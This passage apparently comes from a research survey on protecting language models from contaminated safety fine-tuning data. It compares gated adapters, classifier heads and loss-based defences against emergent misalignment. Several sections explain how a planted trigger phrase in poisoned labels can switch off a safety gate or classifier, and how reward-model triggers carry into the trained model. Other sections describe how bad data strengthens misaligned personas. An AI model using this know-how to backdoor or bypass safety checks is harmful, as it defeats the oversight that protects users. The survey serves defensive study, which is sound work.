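| Zephyr-7B | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Zephyr-7B with a LoRA safety adapter | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Side network, switched on by the classifier | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Retrained copy of the last two layers, switched on by the classifier | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |

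The side network matched or beat LoRA on safety and did less damage to general ability. The remaining losses probably come from harmless requests that the classifier flagged by mistake.

### CLEAR: an adapter with a gate

*CLEAR* (2026), short for Continuous Latent Adapter Routing, replaces the on-off switch with a dial. It adds a LoRA safety adapter to a frozen model and multiplies its contribution by a gate score g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer computes

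Wh + g·ΔWh

where h is the layer's input and ΔW is the adapter's update. As g goes to zero, the second term vanishes and the layer computes Wh, exactly as the base model would. At g = 1 the adapter works at full strength. If Wh gives "refuse" a score of 1.0 and "comply" a score of 2.0, and ΔWh adds 3.0 to "refuse", the model refuses at g = 0.9 (3.7 against 2.0) and complies at g = 0.1 (1.3 against 2.0).

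Before the model answers, a small network, the gate, takes the model's activations on the request and sets one value of g for the whole answer. Some other adapters act only after a special activation token, but here g depends on the content of the request. Training used 261,559 requests from the WildJailbreak collection, about half of them harmful. The gate learns from the harmful-or-harmless labels, while the adapter learns only from harmful requests paired with safe answers.

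The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, are medians of three runs:

| Method | Successful HarmBench attacks | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | School math | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.3 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| LoRA, always on | 0.0 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| CLEAR | 0.5 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |

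CLEAR kept most of the math ability that the other methods lost, but its MMLU score fell by three points, slightly more than the ungated adapter's did. Freezing the base weights therefore did not fully preserve general ability. The gate may have opened partway on harmless exam questions about subjects such as medicine and law.

The gate also separates unsafe requests from safe ones less sharply than its formula suggests. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, unsafe requests scored only 0.09 higher on average than safe ones, yet the rate of successful attacks still fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. The adapter must have been working at similar strength on both. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap in average scores was 0.24.

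### A patch computed without training

The Safety Direction Adapter, which Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, designed for repairing models after someone else has fine-tuned them, needs no gradient training. The developer runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original safety-trained model, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a safety direction v. The patch for a weight matrix W is

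ΔW = λ·v(vᵀW)

Here λ sets the strength of the patch, which amplifies the part of the layer's output along v. If v = (1, 0), λ = 0.2 and the layer's output is (2, 3), the patched output is (2.4, 3). The patch is a rank-1 adapter, so the developer can attach it to any fine-tuned model from the same family and remove it later. The safety adapter in Buffer-and-Reinforce, by contrast, requires training and ends up merged into the model.

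Han and Takahashi tested the patch on public fine-tuned models with 15 benchmarks. The table shows average scores before and after the patch for their main version, and higher is better in every column.

| Model family | Fine-tuned models | Safety | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
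| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

Safety rose in every family, but so did needless refusals, because the patch has no gate and acts on every request. The size of the gains is uncertain because the three models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them, and scoring with only one of them sometimes showed a loss in safety instead of a gain.

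### What bad labels do to a classifier head

None of the main experiments on these three designs deliberately added wrong labels to the safety data. Krishna and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, which contains many natural errors, but they had no cleaned version for comparison. The effect of contamination on these designs must therefore mostly be inferred, which is easiest for a classifier head.

Let η be the true probability that a request with certain activations is harmful, and suppose that 5% of all labels flip at random. A harmful request keeps its label 95% of the time, and a harmless one gets the wrong label 5% of the time. The probability of seeing the label "harmful" is then

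0.95η + 0.05(1 − η) = 0.05 + 0.9η

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula for the observed probability, (1 − 2τ)η + τ, where η is the true probability and τ is the flip rate. When η is one half, the observed probability is also one half, so a head that blocks everything above one half makes the same decisions as it would without the flipped labels. According to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), this holds for any flip rate below 50%.

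The result is very different if the attacker flips every label on requests that contain one phrase. For those requests, the observed probability is 1 − η.

| True probability of harm | With 5% random flips | With every label flipped on requests containing the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.05 |

A head that learns these labels misses harmful requests that contain the phrase but works normally on other requests. Even a linear head can do this if the phrase has its own direction in the activations. Suppose a harmful request normally scores +3, which σ turns into a 95% probability of harm. If the weight on that direction subtracts 6 when the phrase is present, the score falls to −3 and the probability to 5%.

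Random errors can still cause trouble if the threshold is not one half. With 5% of labels flipped, the head's estimate never exceeds 0.95, so a developer who blocks only above 0.96 would block nothing. The ranking of requests stays the same, however, because 0.05 + 0.9η rises whenever η does. The developer can therefore avoid the problem by choosing the threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate on clean, ordinary requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the threshold blocked 0.1% of such traffic.

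Labeling errors that mostly go one way move the decision boundary. If annotators mark 10% of harmful requests as safe but never make the opposite mistake, a request with true probability η of being harmful is labeled harmful with probability 0.9η, which reaches one half only when η is about 0.56. The head then lets through some borderline requests that it should block.

This calculation describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data, and real ones can do worse. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, cite a proof that randomly flipped labels can reduce a linear classifier trained with standard methods to guessing. They also show that a strong penalty on large weights protects most standard methods. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested how accurately a half-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether reviews were positive.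 Accuracy fell from 94% to 91% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 58% with 40% flipped. That experiment trained adapters inside the model, not a head, but it suggests that randomly flipping 5% of labels would do little harm.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether heads are more robust to bad labels when their inputs are more interpretable features extracted from the activations, rather than the activations themselves. They flipped up to half the labels in 113 datasets, each with at most 1,024 training examples. On average the features did not help, so changing a head's inputs is probably not an easy fix for bad labels.

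Planted errors are a greater danger. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that the same small number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, however large the training set. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, made a 12-billion-parameter classifier miss up to 96% of attacks by poisoning 1% of its training data. Both groups fine-tuned language models as classifiers, whereas a head on a frozen model has far fewer parameters to corrupt. But small size alone does not protect a classifier. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single crafted example can be enough to backdoor a linear model. An attacker who can supply only text would have less control over the activations than that proof assumes.

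### Bad labels in the adapter and the patch

CLEAR's gate is a kind of classifier head, but its training gives extra weight to the requests it separates least well, which can amplify labeling errors. For each pair of one unsafe and one safe request, the weight grows with exp(β(g_safe − g_unsafe)), where g is the gate's score and β is a constant. Suppose β is 5 and a clearly harmful request is labeled "safe". If the gate gives it 0.9, pairing it with an unsafe request that also scores 0.9 produces a difference of zero. A correctly labeled pair might score 0.1 and 0.9, a difference of −0.8, so the mislabeled pair would count about 55 times as much. However, the gate performed worse on Gemma-2-2B without this part of the training. With only the basic classification loss, it let 3.25% of HarmBench attacks succeed, compared with none for the full method, and it refused more harmless requests.

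Bad answers in the training data do more harm to the adapter than bad labels do to the gate. If the gate wrongly classifies a request as safe, its output g is close to zero and the base model answers. If the gate works but the adapter has learned to comply with harmful requests, a high g pushes the model toward compliance. The model could then be less safe than it would be without the module.

The Safety Direction Adapter should tolerate random errors in how prompts are grouped. If the same small share ε of each group belongs in the other, the difference between the group averages shrinks to (1 − 2ε) times its original length, or by a tenth when ε is 5%. Its direction stays the same, so scaling it to length 1 restores it completely. Systematic errors would change the direction. Han and Takahashi came closest to testing this when they replaced only the harmless prompts with a different set.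 On one Qwen model, the adapter's effect on answering harmless requests went from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 4.5, while its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

### What the base model does when the module fails

A classifier head cannot cause emergent misalignment, because it generates no text. Its errors can only block harmless requests or let harmful ones reach the base model. An adapter or side network could in principle learn broader misbehavior, but a working gate should keep it mostly switched off during ordinary conversation.

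How much a missed request matters depends on the base model. Without CLEAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 88.5% of unsafe requests on the XSTest benchmark, while Alpaca-7B, an older model trained to follow instructions, refused 9%. If a planted phrase drove the gate to zero, Llama would still refuse most unsafe requests, but Alpaca would refuse few. Zephyr-7B is also vulnerable, because its JailbreakBench safety score rises from 15 to 74 only if the classifier detects the harmful requests.

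A separate module therefore works best as a second layer of protection on a model that already refuses. If that model's earlier safety training was sound, contaminated labels can cancel the module's benefit, but they cannot remove the refusals stored in the frozen weights. If the base model never learned to refuse, the module is the only protection, so a phrase that switches it off leaves the model unprotected.

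### Separate reward scores

Developers can apply the same idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. One part learns to score helpfulness from helpfulness labels only, while the other learns to score harmlessness from safety labels only. The total reward is a weighted sum of the two scores. Bad safety labels then cannot distort the helpfulness score if the two parts are separate models or share only frozen layers. If they share trainable layers, errors in one set of labels can affect both scores.

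Suppose helping with a forged prescription scores 2 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while refusing scores 0 for both. Refusing has the higher total, 0 to −2. If contaminated labels raise the harmlessness score for helping to +1, helping has the higher total, 3 to 0, even though the helpfulness score is still correct.

The separation ends once training begins, because the language model learns from the combined score and stores the result in its ordinary weights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a trigger phrase planted in a reward model can pass into the language model trained with it. Replacing the harmlessness part of the reward model afterward does not remove the trigger from the language model. The developer would have to correct that part and repeat the reinforcement learning from an earlier copy of the language model, but could keep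 the helpfulness part. This is an inference from how the scores combine, not an experimental result.

### Fifty bad examples in a separate module

To train a classifier head in the illustrative case, the developer must again add harmless requests and must also decide where the labels come from. If the developer labels every request in the safety set "harmful", the 50 bad answers have no effect on the head, because its training doesn't use the answers. But if the developer labels a request "harmful" when the recorded answer is a refusal and "safe" when it complies, all 50 requests about forged prescriptions get the wrong label.

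If those 50 errors had fallen at random among the 1,000 requests, the observed probability would be 0.95η and the boundary would move only from 0.50 to 0.53. But they all concern forged prescriptions, so the head learns to classify requests about them as safe. It might also let through requests about forged passports.

The table uses the earlier invented rates of harmful answers, 4% for a chat model and 40% for a raw pretrained one.

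| What learns from the 50 bad examples | What happens to a request about forged prescriptions | Harmful answers, chat model | Harmful answers, raw model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all 1,000 requests count as harmful | The head blocks it | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| The classifier head | The head lets it through to the base model | 4% | 40% |
| CLEAR's adapter, with a correct gate | The gate opens and the adapter favors complying | Possibly most | Possibly most |

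The Safety Direction Adapter would avoid the problem in the same way as the first row, because its main version uses only the prompts. But it needs a model that already refuses, so it could not provide a raw model's first safety training.

If an attacker put an odd phrase into the 50 requests, a head trained on labels taken from the answers could learn that the phrase means "safe". Anyone could then add the phrase to a request about arson and get past the head. The chat model would still refuse 96% of the time, but the raw model would help with 40% of the requests. CLEAR's adapter could be worse, since it might learn to comply whenever the phrase appears, even on top of a chat model. For this dataset, the safest choice is a head trained on labels taken from the requests alone, on top of a chat model that already refuses.

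## The case that data and training objectives matter more than architecture

In the forged-prescription case, the same classifier head works well or badly depending on where its labels come from. Skeptics of architectural containment think something similar is true of every design. They argue that a model becomes broadly harmful because harmful behavior lowers the loss on its training examples. In their view, any parameters that can learn those examples can also learn the harm, so the developer should change the examples or the loss.

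### Why bad advice strengthens a bad character

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* explains the spread of harm in terms of characters. A model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also behave badly on other subjects.

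Suppose a helpful character would give a certain wrong medical answer 1% of the time and a malicious character would give it 60% of the time. If the malicious character starts with a weight of 0.1%, the model gives the wrong answer with probability 1.06%, and the loss on that answer is 4.55. Raising the weight to 50% raises the probability to 30.5% and cuts the loss to 1.19. This calculation does not depend on the number of trainable parameters, as long as they can raise that weight, and a rank-1 adapter can be enough to do so.

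There is good evidence that models contain such characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening a single internal feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and reversing such features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

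In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found activation directions linked to emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, and took the directions from the differences in its activations. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

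### How many bad examples it takes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o with five error rates from 10% to 90%. *Conditional misalignment* mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added misaligned examples to ordinary instruction data.

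| Study | Bad examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Insecure code | Mild misalignment at 75% |
| | Subtly wrong health advice | Misalignment at 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong finance, health or legal advice | Noticeable misalignment only above 75% |
| | Wrong code | No effect at any tested share |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Insecure code | Under 0.4% misaligned answers from GPT-4o at shares up to 90%, though harm remained behind triggers |
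| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Misaligned examples | Substantial dishonesty at 1–5% |

Ouyang and colleagues' result warrants caution. Their charts show little effect on alignment at low error rates, but in their discussion they describe a steep drop in safety with only 10–25% wrong data. Two of the three authors also work for a company that sells training data.

The last row used a different kind of test. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed misaligned medical answers into everyday instructions and measured the change in the model's honesty score. Honesty may be easier to damage than the behavior the other studies measured. The thresholds also depend on what a test can detect. In OpenAI's mixtures, a "toxic persona" feature became substantially more active at a 5% dose, while the misalignment score was still zero.

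The number of bad examples matters as well as their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, with no good advice mixed in. About 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the set (295 examples) did at least as much damage, while training on 1% (59 examples) had little effect.

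Some examples did much more damage than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence from its gradients. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. When they trained on only the 59 most influential examples, repeated for as many steps as the full set, most of the misalignment came back.

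Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the trained model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training could not separate the name from the task using the poisoned lists alone, and the clean lists provided the contrast it needed. Data that was about 5% poisoned therefore did far more harm than data that was entirely poisoned, so a developer cannot count on dilution to weaken a backdoor.

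Longer training increases the risk too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task, so stopping training just before then kept an average of 93% of what the model would have learned. For GPT-4o, where the researchers could not inspect intermediate versions, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

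Models can give misaligned answers even after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports that models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time. Kaczér and colleagues measured a rate of 4.0% after training a small model on insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that harmful content caused the misalignment.

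### Data compared with training method

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied the data and the method separately. They started with a misaligned Llama-3.1-8B "teacher" and trained an aligned copy of the model, the "student", in three ways. The table shows how often the student gave misaligned answers. The teacher gave them 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%.

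| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's word probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Teacher scores the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Changing the prompts made a difference of 32 to 43 points, while changing the method made a difference of at most 14. This supports the skeptics' emphasis on data. But the researchers had filtered the teacher's everyday answers to remove visible misalignment, so a developer who uses another model to write safety examples has to check that model as well as its answers. Every student trained an adapter, so the study does not compare adapters with full fine-tuning.

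In separate experiments on ordinary emergent misalignment, Askin and colleagues varied both the subject (such as medicine or sports) and the kind of request (such as giving advice or summarizing). Harm spread more readily to a new subject than to a new kind of request. This is a concern for safety data because a request for help with arson differs from one about forged prescriptions mainly in subject, so harm learned from one could spread to the other.

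### A penalty for leaving the original model

The simplest change to the loss is a penalty for drifting away from a model that the developer trusts. Kaczér and colleagues used

L = L_CE + λ · D_KL(θ, θ₀)

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, θ is the model in training and θ₀ is the original. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart the two models' word probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. If the original complies with a request 5% of the time and the new model does so 50% of the time, the divergence of the new model from the original is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) = 0.83. With λ = 0.1, as in the study, this adds 0.083 to the loss.

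They compared this penalty with other defenses on Qwen2.5-7B, using datasets of insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The first two columns of results are averages over those four datasets. The other columns show accuracy on useful tasks: algebra in which the operation symbols have swapped meanings, questions in Faroese, and school math that a smaller model learned through reinforcement learning.

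| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) | Altered algebra (%) | Faroese (%) | School math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| 5% random safe data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
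| 5% selected safe data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.1 | 40.3 | |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated emergent misalignment but stopped the model from learning the altered algebra at all. It penalizes every large change in behavior, whether harmful or useful. It did not hurt performance on Faroese, so the loss of useful learning may often be small in practice. Most of these results come from single training runs.

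Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected data, partly because the model can still learn narrow harmful behavior, which they treat as a stand-in for unusual tasks customers might legitimately want. With selected data, the model gave harmful answers on the trained subject about as often as after ordinary fine-tuning (36%). The KL penalty cut this to 19%. The lower rate is better for a developer with contaminated safety data, because help with forged prescriptions is unwanted even if the harmful behavior never spreads to other subjects.

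### Adding safe examples and correcting bad ones

To select safe data, Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example by

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the example's answer, L_aligned is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. An answer with an L_mis of 1.6 and an L_aligned of 1.0 scores about 0.6, while one with an L_mis of 1.1 and the same L_aligned scores about 0.1. The first answer is more useful because a bad character would be unlikely to write it. The researchers left out refusals, which had made answers to general questions less coherent. Adding 5% required only about 270 examples.

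The choice of safe data seems to matter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing in unrelated chat reduced misalignment only slightly. The random examples in Kaczér and colleagues' study worked much better, possibly because they came from a collection built for safety work.

A developer who has found some of the bad examples can correct them instead of deleting them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested this with 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chats. He trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and an average of 28.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned across three runs. He then either deleted a random portion of the bad answers or had another model correct them.

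| Share of bad answers treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad advice barely helped, probably because the remaining 3,424 examples were still more than enough. Correction did better because each new answer also taught the model good behavior. It also improved performance on the useful task. At the 25% level, answers to new medical questions scored 17.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the untouched data, and 12.9 points higher than after deletion.

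Further tests suggest that the benefit comes from the correct content. Rewording the bad advice without fixing it gave no clear benefit. Deleting a quarter of it and adding correct answers to new medical questions brought misalignment down to 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction. So good medical data helps in general, and correcting the bad answers to the original questions probably helps a little more.

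Correct data can also repair a model that has already learned harmful behavior. Epifano trained the misaligned adapter for another 107 steps on corrected answers, and the rate fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same amount of training on ordinary chat reduced it only to 14.9%. The repaired model's medical answers still scored 10.5 points below the original model's. He did not test whether triggers could still bring out the harmful behavior.

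### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training prompts and removes it after training. It works for the same reason as a temporary harmful adapter, but without an adapter to train. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that earlier work with GPT-4.1-mini cut misalignment from about 20% to 3% this way.

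The main difficulty is finding a prompt that works, as the weak result in Kaczér and colleagues' table shows. One of two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts that bring out the bad behavior more strongly before training suppress it better afterward. A developer can therefore test many prompts without training a model on each one. But when Riché and colleagues tried this, their prompts often failed to produce the harmful behavior at all, perhaps because the model refused to follow them. They wrote ten versions of one prompt before settling on an instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

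The prompt also has to describe the right harm. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested prompts that described a hidden preference for an animal with varying precision, and the vague ones failed to suppress it. A developer who does not know what is wrong with the data may be unable to write a precise prompt.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends adding the inoculation instruction only to examples that a filter has flagged. Bad examples that the filter missed increased the unwanted behavior at every error rate tested, while good examples flagged by mistake had little effect. It is therefore better for the filter to flag too many examples than too few. Inoculated models can also still behave harmfully when a trigger is present, and the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behavior back.

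### Removing or blocking the harmful features

Concept ablation removes the harmful directions from the model's activations while it trains. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, each activation h becomes

h − UUᵀh

Removing one direction, u = (1, 0), changes an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4). Training then cannot lower the loss by strengthening the harmful character, because the model cannot represent it along the removed directions.

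Nadaf removed four related directions at several layers during harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow task it was training on. That would be welcome if the task consisted only of bad advice, but it suggests that removing directions could also block useful learning.

Nadaf also removed the same directions from the gradients instead of the activations, and the rate hardly changed (26.6%, against 26.7% in the control). This favors the skeptics, because limiting the direction of the weight update had almost no effect, while changing what the model could represent prevented the harm. However, Nadaf tested only one model, and methods such as Safe LoRA choose their directions differently.

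Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, developed a gentler method that only penalizes the model for strengthening harmful features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when reversed in a misaligned one, and chose 20. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

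max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current strength and z₀ is its strength in the original model. If a feature rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. If it falls to 0.8, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

Across six kinds of harmful data, this cut emergent misalignment by 93% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task (giving bad advice on one subject) fell by a relative 4.1%. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests, the method balanced safety and task performance better than the KL penalty, inoculation prompting or steering did.

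When the researchers trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze every layer after the one with the penalty. They searched that layer again and found other features that could produce misalignment, and blocking those too kept the rate lower. This suggests that the longer training had produced the same behavior through features they hadn't blocked. A developer who blocks known features should therefore keep training short and continue testing for harm.

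### What these methods need, and whether they work with adapters

Those who favor isolation can reply that each method depends on something a developer with contaminated data may not have.

| Method | What the developer needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | An original model that is already safe | The penalty holds the model near unsafe behavior |
| Selected safe data | Trusted examples and deliberately misaligned models | The added examples may be contaminated too |
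| Correction | Some of the bad examples, or correct answers on similar subjects | The bad examples keep their full effect |
| Inoculation prompt | An accurate description of the harm | The prompt may suppress little |
| Ablation or blocking | The features behind the harm in that particular model | The harm can develop through other features |

The other objection is that these methods leave nothing to delete if someone later finds an error. This is true after full fine-tuning, unless the developer kept a backup. Repair may still be quick, as it was for Epifano. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. But the developer has to test whether a repair worked, whereas detaching an adapter restores the original weights exactly.

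A developer can combine the two approaches. Kaczér and colleagues, Epifano, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu all trained LoRA adapters, and their results show that changes to the data and the loss work with an adapter that the developer can later remove. Switching the adapter off also provides the original model for the KL penalty, except with GuardSpace, which would require a separate copy. With GRAFT, the developer could use a flagged bad answer to train the adapter that will be deleted and a corrected version to train the one that will be kept, although none of these studies tried this.

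In the forged-prescription case, correction is the obvious first step. All 50 bad answers openly help with a harmful request, so an automatic judge should find most of them. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice equally, the classifier WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time. If the developer found 45 of the 50 and rewrote them as refusals, the five remaining bad answers would be outnumbered by 45 good ones on the same subject. If the developer deleted the 45 instead, the five bad answers would be the only examples on that subject.

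The 50 bad examples still matter despite the published thresholds. Those thresholds suggest that so few would rarely make a model misbehave on everyday questions, but refusals are more fragile, as plain LoRA's results at the same dose in the GuardSpace experiments showed. A KL penalty would help protect a chat model's existing refusals, but it would keep a raw pretrained model from learning to refuse. If an attacker had put an odd phrase into the 50 requests, the 950 refusals without the phrase could strengthen the backdoor by providing the same kind of contrast as the clean number lists.

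## Does training fewer parameters make the harm narrower or broader?

If bad examples do their damage by strengthening a bad character, it is unclear whether a smaller adapter helps. It might lack the capacity to learn broad misbehavior, which would keep the harm close to the training examples. But it might also lack the capacity to learn what each example teaches, and then the easiest way to fit them all would be to make the whole model behave like someone who would write such answers.

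These ideas predict different effects from raising the rank. If small adapters lack the capacity to learn broad harm, the harm should spread further as rank rises. If they have only enough capacity to learn the shortcut, the harm should spread less as rank rises, except among adapters too small to learn anything. The answer affects cost as well as safety, because low-rank adapters are the cheapest way to fine-tune a large model.

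### One rank-1 adapter is enough

Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose sharply both with one rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Epifano's misaligned model also used only a rank-1 adapter.

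So even the smallest adapters have room for broad harm. The formula for a rank-1 adapter helps explain why. To the layer's output it adds

b(a · x)

where x is the layer's input and a and b are trainable lists of numbers. Because a · x is a single number, the adapter always pushes the output along the same direction b and can vary only how hard it pushes. If b happens to be a direction that makes the model malicious, the adapter doesn't have to learn anything about malice, because the model already has that knowledge from pretraining. The harm stays narrow only if a · x is large on the training subject and close to zero everywhere else.

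### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A rank-1 adapter could learn to push only on questions about the training subject, but little in training favors that solution. Suppose the layer's input has two relevant features. One equals 1 whenever the user wants advice. The other equals 0.2 if the question is medical and 0 otherwise. To fit bad medical advice, the adapter must push by 1 on medical questions.

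| Solution | a | Length of a | Push on medical questions | Push on other requests for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (0, 5) | 5.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Broad | (0.96, 0.19) | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 |

The broad solution needs weights only a fifth as large, so training that starts from small weights and takes small steps reaches it first. Its push also varies less from question to question. If the medical feature varies between 0.1 and 0.3, the narrow solution's push varies between 0.5 and 1.5, while the broad solution's stays between 0.98 and 1.02. The broad solution therefore fits the training data better, and because every training question is medical, no example penalizes it for being broad.

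*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) studied this in real models and concluded that broad misalignment has a lower training loss than narrow misalignment and is more stable.

A synthetic experiment by Askin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on invented tasks in several invented subject areas, then taught it wrong answers in one area. The better the model had learned a task, the further the wrong answers spread to other areas. This correlation was strong, but it rests on only six tasks. A well-learned task probably relies on one mechanism that serves every area, so changing that mechanism for one area changes it for the others.

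If the data also includes correct examples on non-medical subjects, the push on those requests must be 0, and only the narrow solution fits. Contaminated safety data usually includes such examples, so experiments on entirely bad data probably overstate how far harm from contaminated data would spread.

Rank doesn't matter in this example, because a rank-1 adapter can represent both solutions. It should matter more when the training task is complicated.

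### Misalignment at different ranks

Writing insecure code is a complicated task because each request needs its own security hole, and a small adapter may be unable to learn which flaw fits which request. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the research group FAR.AI, proposed that a constrained method such as LoRA instead amplifies the model's existing character that prefers insecure code. If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because very small adapters would learn nothing and very large ones could learn the task itself.

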